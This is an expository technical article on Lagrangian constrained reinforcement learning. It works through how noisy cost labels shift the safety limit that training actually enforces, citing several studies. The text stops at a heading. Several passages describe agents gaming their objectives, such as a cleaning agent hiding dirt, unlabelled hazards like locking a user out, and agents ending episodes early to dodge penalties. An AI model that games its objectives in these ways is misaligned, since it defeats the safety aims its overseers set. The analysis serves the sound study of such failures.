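# Noisy and Asymmetric Cost Labels in Lagrangian Constrained Reinforcement Learning

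## How cost labels steer Lagrangian training

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes its situation, picks an action and receives a number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to increase total reward. Constrained reinforcement learning uses the reward to describe the task and adds a second number, the cost, to mark what should not happen while the agent does it. It also limits how much cost the agent may accumulate.

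The usual mathematical model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), for which researchers tend to cite Eitan Altman's 1999 book. Its publisher, Routledge, describes the book's subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formalism for agents that must stay safe while they learn, mainly because safety engineering already treats avoiding hazards as a requirement separate from the system's performance.

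A CMDP consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which an action leads from one state to the next, a reward r_t and a cost c_t at each step t, and a cost limit d. One attempt at the task is an episode, and it lasts at most H steps, the horizon. The return is the total reward of an episode. Write J_R(π) for the expected return of policy π and J_C(π) for its expected total cost. The problem is then:

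maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d, where J_C(π) = E[c_0 + c_1 + … + c_(H−1)]

Suppose an agent manages a user's files by tidying folders, merging reports, and freeing disk space. It earns reward for finished tasks and incurs a cost of 1 for each action that destroys something the user wanted to keep. Let H be 200 actions and d be 2. The constraint then allows an average of two destructive actions per episode, so a set of 100 episodes satisfies it exactly if 98 have no destructive actions and two have 100 each. Ray and colleagues mention stricter variants, such as a cap on the probability that an episode's cost passes some threshold, but constraining the average is the common case.

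Papers differ on discounting, which shrinks later rewards or costs by a factor γ per step. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025) discounts both return and cost. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) discounts the reward but sums the cost without discounting. For 0-or-1 labels, the undiscounted sum is easier to interpret because it is a count. With a discount of γ = 0.99, a file lost at step 200 would count only about 0.14 times as much as one lost at the first step.

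### The multiplier as a price

A designer could skip the limit and subtract a fixed penalty from the reward, but Ray and colleagues point out that nobody can work out before training which penalty produces the wanted level of safety. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, illustrate this problem with simulated robots trained to keep their average motor torque below 25%. A fixed weight of 0.1 on torque brought one robot, Walker2d, down to 13.6% but left another, Humanoid, at 28.5%. A third, HalfCheetah, met the limit with the same weight, but its reward was −0.4, compared with 2,989.5 with no penalty. Their own method, which adjusts the weight during training, kept about half of HalfCheetah's reward and ended at 26.7% torque, slightly over the limit.

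An adjustable weight of this kind is a Lagrange multiplier, λ. It enters the training objective, the Lagrangian:

J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

Training alternates between two updates. The policy update treats λ as fixed. Since λd is then a constant, the policy in effect trains on the reward r_t − λc_t at each step, as *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) sets out, and any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can do that. The limit d has no influence on this step. It matters only in the other update, a point that *Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG* (2020) makes explicitly:

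λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

Here η is a step size. The multiplier rises while cost exceeds the limit, falls while cost is below it, and stops at zero.

This example uses three settings from the experiments of Spoor and colleagues, where λ starts at 1, η is 0.035 and d is 25. Every cost label in the example is correct. The mean costs below are invented, but they follow the usual pattern of a policy that incurs high costs early in training.

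| Update | Mean cost per episode | Excess over d | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | +25 | 1 + 0.035 × 25 = 1.875 |
| 2 | 35 | +10 | 1.875 + 0.035 × 10 = 2.225 |
| 3 | 20 | −5 | 2.225 − 0.035 × 5 = 2.050 |

Between updates the policy trains at the new weight, which is why cost falls from one row to the next. After the third update λ drops a little, and the agent can again accept some cost in exchange for reward. If the process settles, either cost equals d and λ is positive, or cost is below d and λ is zero. It may not settle; *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) describes cost and multiplier values that oscillated throughout training. According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), a high final λ means that the agent gives up a lot of reward to bring cost down.

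Software often computes the update to λ differently. *Lagrangian Methods*, in the SafePO library's documentation, uses the same limit, step size and example episode cost of 50, but applies the update with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step by the size of recent gradients. Adam's first step moves λ by roughly 0.035, whereas the plain rule would move it by 0.875.

With correct labels, the plain rule brings the average cost reasonably close to d. On four navigation tasks with d = 25, where the simulator computes the cost, Spoor and colleagues measured final average costs of 19.9, 25.4, 25.5 and 26.7. The rule acts on the average of the cost labels it receives, so real hazards affect it only through those labels.

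### One label, two jobs

A simulator can automatically check whether a robot hit an obstacle, but no such check exists for the file agent, because whether a deletion was destructive depends on what the user wanted to keep. A classifier therefore assigns each action a cost label of 1 if it judges the action hazardous and 0 if it judges it safe.

That label then enters training at two places, and the code of OmniSafe, a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, keeps them neatly apart. First the code passes the mean episode cost to the multiplier update. Then it computes, for each action, the quantity that drives the policy update:

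(A_R − λA_C) / (1 + λ)

The advantages A_R and A_C measure how much more reward or cost followed an action than the agent's value estimates predicted. Training makes the action more likely if A_R minus the Lagrange multiplier times A_C is positive, and less likely if it is negative. Cost labels therefore affect training in two ways. Their average sets the multiplier, and the labels on individual actions determine which actions the policy learns to avoid.

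Suppose the file agent frees disk space by deleting an old folder, with a reward advantage of 0.6 and a cost advantage of 0.5. At λ = 1 the numerator is 0.1, and training reinforces the deletion. At λ = 1.875 it is about −0.34, and training discourages the deletion. If the classifier had labelled the deletion safe and the cost advantage had come out at zero, the numerator would be 0.6 at every λ, so raising λ would not discourage the deletion.

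Cost labels affect both the multiplier λ and the direction of the policy update, and label errors can disrupt one without the other. Shuffling the labels among the 200 steps of each episode leaves the λ update unchanged but makes the policy update discourage more or less arbitrary actions. Halving every label preserves the direction of the cost term in the policy update. If the algorithm standardises its advantages, the policy step is unchanged, as Shmueli and Shperberg show for any uniform rescaling of cost. But the multiplier update uses half the real cost, so λ stays too low.

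The policy update and the λ update can use different cost signals, and several methods deliberately do this. Tessler and colleagues train the policy on a discounted "guiding" penalty, which is easier to learn from, and update λ using the original constraint. Their convergence proof assumes that the policy satisfies the original constraint wherever the guiding penalty reaches a local minimum. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) trains teams of agents that share one constraint, such as robots carrying a load together. It updates the policy using the share of the cost attributed to each agent, and updates λ using the team's undivided mean episode cost.

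Shmueli and Shperberg separate the signals most fully. They train a team mostly inside a world model, a learned simulator that also predicts cost. Predicted cost determines the direction of the policy update, while the cost of real episodes sets the Lagrange multiplier. Their measurements support using real costs for the multiplier, since the world model predicted less cost than the agents incurred in 17 of 18 runs, by about a third in the two settings for which they give percentages. In a simulated battle, the one case where they give a figure, the part of the model that predicts cost contributed little to this underestimate. Forecasts of where the agents would go next seem to have contributed more.

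On that battle, with a limit of zero lost units, λ reached 0.54 when it was updated from real cost and 0.22 when it was updated from predicted cost. Average losses were 2.05 and 2.49 of eight units, at the same win rate. The difference in losses might be due to chance, since each setting had three runs and the spread was about 0.4, but the difference in λ is far too large for that. When λ was instead fixed at 5, which was too high, the agents avoided combat and won no battles.

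The same split could apply to the file agent, with people reviewing a few whole episodes to set λ and the classifier labeling every step to guide the policy.

### Missed hazards, false alarms and miscalibrated scores

Take ten episodes of the file agent, 2,000 actions in all, of which 40 really destroyed something.

A missed hazard is a hazardous step that the classifier labels safe. For example, the agent runs a clean-up script with a routine-looking name, the script deletes the only copy of a dataset, and the classifier labels the step 0. If the classifier misses 10 of the 40 destructive actions, the miss rate β is 0.25.

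A false alarm is a safe action that the classifier labels hazardous, such as deleting temporary files that the agent itself created. If the classifier flags 49 of the 1,960 safe actions, the false-alarm rate α is 0.025.

The noise is asymmetric because α and β differ. The false-alarm rate is one tenth of the miss rate, but it produces almost five times as many errors because safe actions are so common. The labels count 30 + 49 = 79 hazards, which gives a labelled cost of 7.9 per episode, while the true cost, J, is 4.0. The multiplier update compares 7.9 with d, so the limit applies to labelled cost instead of true cost. The policy update also treats the ten missed hazards as safe and 49 harmless actions as hazards.

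Many classifiers output a score between 0 and 1 that users treat as the probability that an action is hazardous. The scores are miscalibrated if they don't match how often hazards occur. For example, one in five actions with a score of 0.2 should be destructive. Suppose 100 actions get that score and 50 of them are destructive. If the designer uses the scores directly as costs, they add up to 20 hazards instead of 50. If the designer turns the scores into labels with a threshold of 0.5, all 100 actions get a 0, and the labels miss all 50 hazards. A classifier can be miscalibrated even if it correctly ranks every action from safest to most dangerous.

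Such errors also carry over to anything trained on the labels. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) describes a cost function learned from preference labels, with noise added to a growing share of them. In a robot navigation task, the distance between the learned and true cost distributions rose from 16.8 with clean labels to 36.8 at 10% noise and 82.8 at 30%. In a highway driving task, it rose only from 5.9 to 9.4, which the paper attributes to the clear boundaries in driving, such as lane lines.

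### Sampling noise and hazards that nobody specified

Two other problems look like label error in a training log and need different remedies.

J_C is an expected cost, which training has to estimate from sampled episodes. Zheng and colleagues call the textbook update an idealised template for this reason, and Shmueli and Shperberg update λ using the cost of one episode at a time. If the file agent takes destructive actions roughly independently, at an average of 4 per episode, a single episode will often contain 2 or 6 even when every label is correct. Averaging over 100 episodes cuts the typical error from about 2 to about 0.2, but it doesn't correct wrong labels. With the error rates above, adding episodes brings the estimate closer to 7.9 instead of the true mean of 4. Results also vary between training runs. In one navigation task of Spoor and colleagues, ten runs with a limit of 25 had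 a mean cost of 24.85 and a standard deviation of 8.39, so some runs presumably far exceeded the limit without any label error.

The other problem is that the definition of cost can leave out a hazard. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), a simulated cleaning agent incurs cost if it covers dirt up or still carries undelivered dirt at the end of the episode. The program computes both conditions exactly, so α and β are zero, but any other way of cheating incurs no cost. Likewise, if the guidelines for the file agent define "destructive" as deleting or overwriting, an agent that locks its user out of a folder gets a correct label of 0. Even careful relabelling by the same guidelines would confirm that 0, because label error is defined relative to a specification.

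Ray and colleagues address the broader objection that constrained reinforcement learning only moves the problem of specifying what people want from the reward to the cost. They answer that designers can learn cost functions from human data, just as they learn reward functions. Learning costs from data helps with hazards that people recognise but forgot to write down, though it also introduces labelling errors that an exact, hand-written rule does not have.

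### What "positive" means

"Positive" here means hazardous, so a false positive is a false alarm and a false negative is a missed hazard. Several papers on noisy rewards use the terms the opposite way because they treat a correct answer as the positive outcome. In *Rate or Fate?* (2026), which models the noise with the same pair of flip rates, a false positive is an incorrect solution that receives positive reward. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026), it is an incorrect reasoning step that receives a high reward. In both cases something bad is labeled as good, so a false-positive rate from either paper corresponds to the miss rate β, not to α.

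The Greek letters are no safer. Shmueli and Shperberg write β for the multiplier, and Tessler and colleagues write α for the cost limit.

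## Calculating the limit that noisy labels enforce

Over ten episodes, the file agent had a true cost of 4.0 and a labelled cost of 7.9. If the label error is uniform and every episode lasts H steps, a formula relates true cost to labelled cost for any policy. It also gives the limit on true cost that training actually enforces.

On average, J of an episode's H steps are hazardous and H − J are safe. The classifier flags a share 1 − β of the hazardous steps and a share α of the safe ones:

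labelled cost = (1 − β)J + α(H − J) = αH + (1 − α − β)J

With the file agent's numbers (H = 200, α = 0.025, β = 0.25, J = 4) this comes to 5 + 0.725 × 4 = 7.9. The multiplier stops rising once labelled cost is at or below d, so training imposes αH + (1 − α − β)J ≤ d. Solving for J gives the enforced limit:

J ≤ (d − αH) / (1 − α − β)

The term αH is the false-alarm floor, the labelled cost of a policy that never does anything hazardous. Each additional real hazard raises the labelled cost by 1 − α − β. For the file agent, the floor is 5 and the limit d is 2, so an agent that never destroyed a file would still violate the constraint as measured by the labelled cost.

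Epidemiologists know this equation well because tests that miss some infections and flag some healthy people distort estimates of a disease's prevalence. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives the equation for patients instead of steps, then solves it for the true prevalence. The same inversion can also correct cost labels. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves the version for a single reward. The expected noisy reward is (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁) times the true reward, plus ρ₀, where ρ₀ is the chance that a true 0 becomes a 1 and ρ₁ is the chance that a true 1 becomes a 0. For cost labels, these are α and β, and summing over H labels gives the formula above.

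Cai and colleagues' result assumes that the error rates are the same for every case and that, given the truth, a flip does not depend on the policy's random choices. They acknowledge that real verifiers can break the first assumption, for instance when a stock phrase makes a verifier more likely to accept a wrong answer. If the file agent's classifier misses a larger share of hazards in scripts than in single deletions, β depends on how often the agent runs scripts, so the enforced limit shifts as the policy changes.

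The division also requires α + β < 1. At α + β = 1 the classifier flags hazardous and safe steps equally often, and the labelled cost is αH whatever the agent does. Above 1, extra hazards would lower the labelled cost. *Rate or Fate?* examines whether learning from noisy rewards collapses beyond some noise level. For a cost constraint with uniform error, α + β = 1 is one such level, but the false-alarm floor usually causes problems at much lower error rates.

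### A 1,000-step example

Let H be 1,000 and d be 25. With α = 1% and β = 20%, false alarms alone use up 10 of the 25, and dividing the remaining 15 by 0.79 gives an enforced limit of 19.0. With no false alarms and β = 50%, the enforced limit is 25/0.5 = 50, twice the intended limit. With α = 3%, the floor on measured cost is 30, above the limit of 25, so no policy is feasible however few hazards the classifier misses, and the multiplier keeps rising.

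The table gives the enforced limit for more combinations. With correct labels it would be 25.

| False-alarm rate α | β = 0 | β = 20% | β = 50% | β = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0 | 31.3 | 50.0 | 125.0 |
| 0.5% | 20.1 | 25.2 | 40.4 | 102.6 |
| 1% | 15.2 | 19.0 | 30.6 | 78.9 |
| 1.5% | 10.2 | 12.7 | 20.6 | 54.1 |
| 2% | 5.1 | 6.4 | 10.4 | 27.8 |
| 3% | none | none | none | none |

A miss rate of 80% is plausible. *Catching One in Five* (2026) evaluated a language model that judges transaction agents in live use, and put its recall, the share of real defects it catches, at about 0.2. That figure counts defect patterns rather than single turns, so it gives only a rough estimate of β. The paper calculates that if such a judge flags 10% of cases, the true defect rate is between 29% and 56%, depending on the judge's exact recall and the assumed false-alarm rate.

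### The limit at which the errors cancel

With α = 1% and β = 20%, the labels are too strict at d = 25. At d = 100 they are too lax, since the enforced limit is 90/0.79 = 113.9. The two kinds of error cancel when the classifier raises as many false alarms as it misses hazards, which means α(H − J) = βJ. Solving this for J gives the cost at which labelled and true cost agree, and if the designer happens to choose that value as the limit, training enforces exactly what the designer wrote down:

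d = αH / (α + β)

In the example this is 10/0.21, or about 47.6. For any other d, the enforced limit differs from d by

((α + β)d − αH) / (1 − α − β)

which is negative below the cancelling limit and positive above it. *Potential for Bias in Prevalence Estimates*, a review of studies that tested populations for COVID-19 antibodies, gives the same balance as a formula for bias: the false positives among healthy people minus the infections that the test misses, both as shares of the population.

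For a given horizon, the cancelling limit depends only on the ratio of β to α, so halving both rates leaves it at 47.6. Halving them does move the enforced limit closer to d. At d = 25, it rises from 19.0 to 22.3.

*Combined multiplex panel test results are a poor estimate of disease prevalence* shows both directions of error in one simulation of a test panel that distinguishes types of bacterial infection. Each test has a false-alarm rate of 0.25% and a miss rate of 20%, so the errors cancel at a prevalence of about 1.2%. Most of the types were rare enough for the tests to overcount them, but the tests undercounted the most common type, which had a prevalence of 3.8%. On a 1,000-step task, a cost classifier with these error rates would enforce a limit of 9.4 if the limit were set to 10, and 28.2 if it were set to 25.

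False alarms and misses cancel only in the total. At a true cost of 47.6, about 9.5 of the labelled hazards are false alarms, and the classifier misses just as many real ones. The multiplier update therefore uses the correct total, but the policy update still trains on every wrong label.

### Why false alarms dominate when hazards are rare

An agent that just meets a limit of 25 in 1,000 steps takes 39 safe steps for every hazardous one. One percentage point of the false-alarm rate α therefore adds 9.75 to the labelled cost, while one percentage point of the miss rate β subtracts 0.25. Starting from correct labels, a 1% false-alarm rate lowers the enforced limit from 25 to 15.2, whereas a 1% miss rate raises it to 25.3. A miss rate of about 28% would loosen the limit by as much as a 1% false-alarm rate tightens it.

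*When Bayes goes bad* (2026) finds the same pattern in simulated test results, with true prevalence ranging from 0.1% to 99.9%. The error in the observed share of positives depends mostly on the false-positive rate when a condition is rare and on the miss rate when it is very common.

An error tolerance that is acceptable in another field can be too loose for a cost limit. *Potential for Bias in Prevalence Estimates* uses a tolerance of two percentage points and considers the raw share of positive tests a good estimate of prevalence if the test is right about 99% of the time for both infected and healthy people. In a 1,000-step episode with a limit of 25 hazards, an error of two percentage points is 20 hazards.

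A constraint is feasible only if α is below d/H, or equal to d/H for a policy with no hazards. That threshold is 2.5% in the 1,000-step example and 1% for the file agent. Lengthening the episodes without raising d lowers the threshold. At α = 1%, the floor is 1 for a 100-step episode but 25 for a 2,500-step episode. A limit of zero allows no false alarms. *SafeDreamer* (2023), which learns a model of its environment and of the costs, had a mild form of this problem. The learned model can predict a small positive cost even in a safe state, so the paper set the limit at 2.0 instead of 0 and found that the agents' cost in vision tasks consistently converged to nearly zero.

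### What uniform error does to the multiplier

With a fixed horizon, uniform error changes which limit training enforces, but it does not change which policy is best under that limit. Write J* for the enforced limit and put the formula for labelled cost into the Lagrangian:

J_R − λ(labelled cost − d) = J_R − λ(1 − α − β)(J − J*)

The right-hand side is the Lagrangian for correct labels with limit J* and multiplier λ(1 − α − β). Training on the noisy labels therefore targets the same policy as training on correct labels with limit J*, except that λ must settle 1/(1 − α − β) times as high. This factor is 1.27 for α = 1% and β = 20%, 2 for a 50% miss rate with no false alarms, and 5 for an 80% miss rate with no false alarms. False alarms cancel when comparing actions because every action leads to the same expected number of them over the rest of a fixed-length episode.

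λ takes longer to reach the value it needs when the classifier misses hazards. If it misses half of them, the plain update moves λ half as far for the same excess of true cost over J*, and λ has twice as far to go. Starting from zero, λ would need roughly four times as many updates if costs followed the same course. An algorithm that rescales the cost gradient to match the size of the reward gradient, as Spoor and colleagues do, should offset most of the halving in the policy update, so λ needs to change less.

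These calculations hold for expected values. Random errors also make it harder to tell from each batch of labels which actions are hazardous. At α = 1.5% and no missed hazards, an agent with a true cost of 10 would have a labelled cost of about 25, and about 15 of the flagged steps would be harmless. Such errors average out with more data, but an agent with a limited training budget may end up with a worse policy than calculated.

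### When the agent can end the episode

The file agent may be able to stop before its 200 actions are up by declaring the task finished. Its episodes then have a variable length L, and the expected length replaces H:

labelled cost = αE[L] + (1 − α − β)J

The agent can now lower the first term by stopping, because false alarms add a penalty of λα in the Lagrangian for every step it takes, whether or not the step is hazardous.

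Suppose the agent has tidied the folders and still has to merge some reports, which would take 60 harmless actions and earn a reward of 1.2. At α = 0.025, those actions bring 1.5 expected false alarms. With λ = 1, the expected penalty of 1.5 exceeds the reward, so the agent does better by leaving the reports unmerged. With correct labels, the 60 actions would incur no penalty, and merging would be worthwhile at any λ.

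Early stopping can also make an infeasible constraint feasible. An agent that causes no real hazards satisfies the labelled constraint as long as its average episode is no longer than d/α. For the file agent this is 2/0.025 = 80 actions, so the safety constraint acts as an unintended limit on episode length. Shorter episodes also raise the enforced limit on real hazards. In the 1,000-step example with α = 1% and β = 20%, the limit rises from 19.0 for full-length episodes to 25.3 for 500-step episodes, which allows more than two and a half times as many hazards per step.

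Language models are especially vulnerable to this because the model itself ends the episode when it finishes its response, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out. The paper also describes LEASH, a method that constrains length on purpose. Its Lagrange multiplier strengthens a length penalty when responses exceed a target and relaxes it when they are shorter. A cost classifier with false alarms can have a similar effect by accident.

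The incentive to stop can also arise from ordinary rewards. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves a version of this for an idealised agent that knows its environment perfectly and gets an implicit reward of 0 after its death. Death is the worst outcome for the agent if all other rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best if they lie between −1 and 0. Costs learned from people's preferences can create the same problem even when every label is correct. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) analyses a reward signal learned from comparisons, where adding a constant to the reward at every step fits the data equally well. In tasks of varying length, that arbitrary constant can determine whether ending the episode is desirable.

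*Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) gives an example in which every state has a cost of 10 except the successful end state, which has a cost of 0. A human demonstration passes through four costly states, for a total of 40. An agent that takes a detour and succeeds totals 60, while one that fails at the third state totals 30, less than the human. The paper reports that policies trained from a random start sometimes learned to end episodes early in this way.

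The amount of harm depends on how an episode can end. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) compared rewards that were always negative with rewards centred on zero. Negative rewards worked better when completing the task was the only way to finish early. In tasks with other ways to finish, such as GoToDoor, they led to shorter episodes and a lower success rate.

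*Mitigating the Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation* (2026) reports a similar effect from deliberately penalizing language-model agents for length. On the benchmark BrowseComp-Plus, the penalty cut the average number of turns from 5.41 to 4.66 and the success rate from 29.50% to 22.58%. One of the paper's methods, which trains the model to be brief without a flat penalty, averaged 4.93 turns with a success rate of 29.60%. So brevity itself probably didn't lower the success rate, at least down to 4.93 turns.

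Tasks that reward the agent for staying active have some protection against false alarms. In Gymnasium's *Hopper*, a one-legged simulated robot gets a reward of 1 for each step on which it has not fallen, plus a reward for forward speed, and a fall ends the episode. Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* adds a cost of 1 for every step above a speed of about 0.74. A robot hopping just below that speed gets a reward of roughly 1.74 per step. At α = 1% and λ = 10, false alarms would subtract only 0.1 per step, too little to make falling over worthwhile. But at α = 3%, no full-length episode can meet a limit of 25, so λ keeps rising, and above about 58 the penalty from false alarms exceeds the reward for hopping.

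*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) recommends either a bonus for each step the agent survives or a penalty for ending the episode. A fixed bonus can't offset λα exactly, because λ changes during training. If the designer knows α, it is better to add α to an episode's labelled cost for each step remaining before the horizon H. The false-alarm term is then αH for every policy, and the fixed-horizon formula applies again.

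### What an overly strict limit costs

Whether a shift from 25 to 19 or 10 matters depends on how much reward the agent must give up to avoid the additional hazards. In the March 2026 revision of their study, Spoor and colleagues measured this trade-off with correct labels on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a suite of simulated robot tasks. In four, a small robot moves around a plane. It follows a circle without crossing a boundary (PointCircle), travels to a series of goals (PointGoal), presses a series of buttons (PointButton) or pushes a box to a series of places (PointPush). In the other four, robots with legs or jointed bodies move as fast as they can without exceeding a speed limit.

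For each task, the researchers trained policies with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 and plotted the policies' returns against their costs. The upper edge of the plot is the return-cost frontier, the best return found at each level of cost. They then compared three ways of setting λ at two cost limits per task: a fixed value chosen from the earlier runs, the plain gradient update, and a PID update. They ran every setting ten times, for a total of 2,480 runs of 35 million steps each.

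The slope of the frontier at a given point is the reward lost per unit reduction in cost. For PointCircle, the slope was steep below a cost of about 20 and fairly flat above. For PointButton, it hardly changed. For the one-legged Hopper, it was steep up to about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again. A false-alarm rate that moves the enforced limit by 10 can therefore reduce reward slightly at one limit and substantially at another, even within the same task.

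The PID update is named after a standard type of industrial controller. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* treats the plain update as integral control, which responds to the excess cost accumulated so far. The paper adds one term for the current excess and another for how fast cost is changing, and claims better performance and less sensitivity to settings.

Spoor and colleagues found that no method was consistently best. Across 16 combinations of task and limit, the best result within the limit came from the gradient update in seven, PID in six and the fixed multiplier in two. In the remaining one, PointGoal at a limit of 25, all three exceeded the limit. Average cost exceeded the limit in four combinations with the gradient update and in seven with PID. These results are weak evidence about PID in general, because they tried only one configuration, with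 the rate-of-change term switched off. They also used only one learning algorithm for the main experiments, and preliminary runs with another gave a differently shaped frontier.

Their results for the gradient update on the four navigation tasks put a price on strictness:

| Task | Return at d = 25 | Return at d = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| PointCircle | 41.8 | 42.4 |
| PointGoal | 22.8 | 6.6 |
| PointButton | 5.6 | 0.5 |
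| PointPush | 4.4 | 0.6 |

On PointGoal, tightening the limit from 25 to 10 reduced the return by 71%, from 22.8 to 6.6. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal*, PointGoal episodes end only at 1,000 steps, so the fixed-horizon formula applies. If the classifier mislabels 1.5% of safe steps (α = 1.5%) and misses no hazards, a limit of 25 becomes an enforced limit of (25 − 15)/0.985 = 10.2. A designer who sets a limit of 25 with this classifier should therefore expect a return closer to 6.6 than to 22.8.

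That link comes from arithmetic, since Spoor and colleagues did not train on noisy labels. The nearest experiment, in *TraCeS* (2025), corrupted labels for whole trajectories, and reward fell gradually as the noise increased. The calculated return could be too high or too low. Random false alarms make it harder to learn which places are dangerous, which might push the return below 6.6. The return at d = 10 also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 3.1. A different multiplier update could change the outcome too. With PID, the agents hardly responded to the tighter limit and ended with a return of 22.3 and an average cost of 27.5.

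In PointCircle, by contrast, the same tightening did not measurably reduce the return with the gradient update, though the returns at d = 25 were scattered enough to hide a moderate drop. With PID, the return fell from 46.1 to 41.3.

Individual runs often exceed a limit that their average satisfies, so Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than they need. False alarms already make the enforced limit stricter than d, and lowering d tightens it further. On a 1,000-step task with α = 1.5%, lowering d from 25 to 20 reduces the enforced limit from 10.2 to 5.1.

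## Choosing how to collect and learn cost labels

The error rates α and β depend partly on the designer, who decides how much behaviour each label covers, what question the labeller answers, and who or what does the labelling. Learning a cost function from the labels can introduce errors even when every answer is correct.

### What to ask, and whom

A labeller can judge single steps, segments of an episode or whole episodes. Step labels show exactly where a hazard occurred, but the file agent needs 200 per episode, one for each action. Labelling a whole episode once takes little work, but the learning method must infer which actions caused the hazard. Assigning cost to too many steps creates false alarms, and assigning it to too few misses hazards.

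The form of the question put to labellers matters too. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, ask only for yes-or-no judgements, because people find them more intuitive than numerical scores and give them more consistently. People can also judge which of two episodes was safer without a fixed standard of safety, but their answers only rank the episodes and don't give the cost of each. A learned cost function can reproduce that ranking perfectly and still get the average cost wrong, and the limit applies to the average.

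A person can recognise hazards that nobody has written down, such as an aggressive lane change, but every label takes time. A hand-written rule takes little effort to apply and is consistent, but it repeats the same mistakes. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a walking robot that counts as unsafe above a speed of about 2.34. The robot's observations contain only its speed at the end of each step, which can differ from its speed during the step. A rule with its threshold 5% below the limit still missed 2 of 100 unsafe samples. A model that judges behaviour directly may miss far more. The language model that judged transaction agents caught about a fifth of real defects.

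In most of the experiments below, a script computed the labels from the simulator's true cost. The errors therefore come from how the researchers collected the labels and learned from them, and human labelers would add mistakes of their own.

### How segment labels become step labels

Chirra and colleagues call their method Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF). It works as follows:

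1. The labeller watches a whole episode, which the software then cuts into segments of k steps.
2. The labeller marks a segment unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe step.
3. Every step in the segment inherits the segment's label.
4. A neural network learns from these inherited labels to predict the probability that a step is safe.
5. Steps with a predicted probability below one half get a cost of 1, and all others get 0.
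6. A standard Lagrangian algorithm trains the policy on these costs, the new policy produces new episodes, and the cycle repeats.

The third step looks crude, but when Chirra and colleagues tried a more exact method, the gradients either vanished or exploded. If p_t is the probability that step t is safe, a segment from step i to step j is safe with probability p_i × … × p_j. The more exact method fits this product to the segment labels, but over a long segment the product shrinks to almost zero. Chirra and colleagues therefore replace the probability that the segment is unsafe, 1 − ∏p_t, with ∏(1 − p_t), which would be the probability that every step in it is unsafe. The logarithm of this second product is a sum over steps, so the problem becomes ordinary classification of single steps.

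The replacement builds in false alarms. If the file agent destroys one file in a segment of ten actions, the nine harmless actions inherit the unsafe label as well. Suppose it takes destructive actions independently at an average of 4 per 200-action episode. The share of safe actions with an unsafe label then grows quickly with the length of the segment:

| Segment length k | Safe actions that inherit an unsafe label |
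|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 10 | 17% |
| 20 | 32% |
| 50 | 63% |
| 200 | 98% |

A designer who used the inherited labels directly as costs, with segments of ten, would count about 37 hazards per episode instead of 4. False alarms alone would contribute about 33, far above the limit of 2.

### When the classifier recovers the right cost

The classifier can be much more accurate than its training labels because the same kind of action occurs in many segments. For a given action in a given situation, let g be how often it occurs in segments labelled safe and b how often in segments labelled unsafe. Chirra and colleagues show that the best possible prediction of its safety is g/(g + b), so the action gets a cost of 1 exactly when b is greater than g. If the labeller makes no mistakes, a hazardous action never occurs in a segment labelled safe, so it always gets a cost of 1. A safe action correctly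 gets a cost of 0 as long as g is at least as large as b.

This amounts to a majority vote, so the result changes abruptly with segment length. In the file example with independent hazards, a perfect classifier removes every false alarm for segments of up to 35 actions, but flags every safe action for segments of 36 or more. The designer should therefore choose segments short enough that most are safe under the current policy.

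In practice, though, certain harmless actions tend to accompany hazards. Suppose the file agent lists a folder's contents before deleting anything, and 60% of the segments with a listing also contain a destructive deletion. The classifier then flags every listing, including those in the 40% of segments that are safe. Because these false alarms fall on particular harmless actions, their rate depends on the policy, and the enforced-limit formula with a single α is only an approximation.

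The majority vote also corrects the labeller's occasional random mistakes. If the labeller misses 30% of the segments in which a particular script destroys data, the script still gets a cost of 1. But if the labeller misses most segments containing one kind of hazard, the vote makes the error permanent. At a miss rate of 60%, the script gets a cost of 0 every time.

Chirra and colleagues prove that the learned cost is never lower than the true cost, so a policy that meets the limit on learned cost also meets it on true cost. The proof assumes an error-free labeller, data that cover every state, and a classifier that reaches the optimum. They expect false alarms to decrease with more data or shorter segments, but guarantee there are none only when segments are one step long. Collecting more episodes from the same policy would barely change the ratio of g to b, but episodes from a safer policy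 would help because more of their segments would be safe.

If the learned cost is too high in some region, the policy avoids that region and collects no new labels to correct the error. The errors that last are therefore mostly false alarms, since the policy does visit regions where the cost is too low, and the labels it collects there reveal the mistake. Chirra and colleagues suggest that this feedback loop partly explains why their policies were overly cautious when they kept only the latest 100,000 steps of feedback. They also suspect that discarding old labels made the classifier forget.

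### How well RLSF worked

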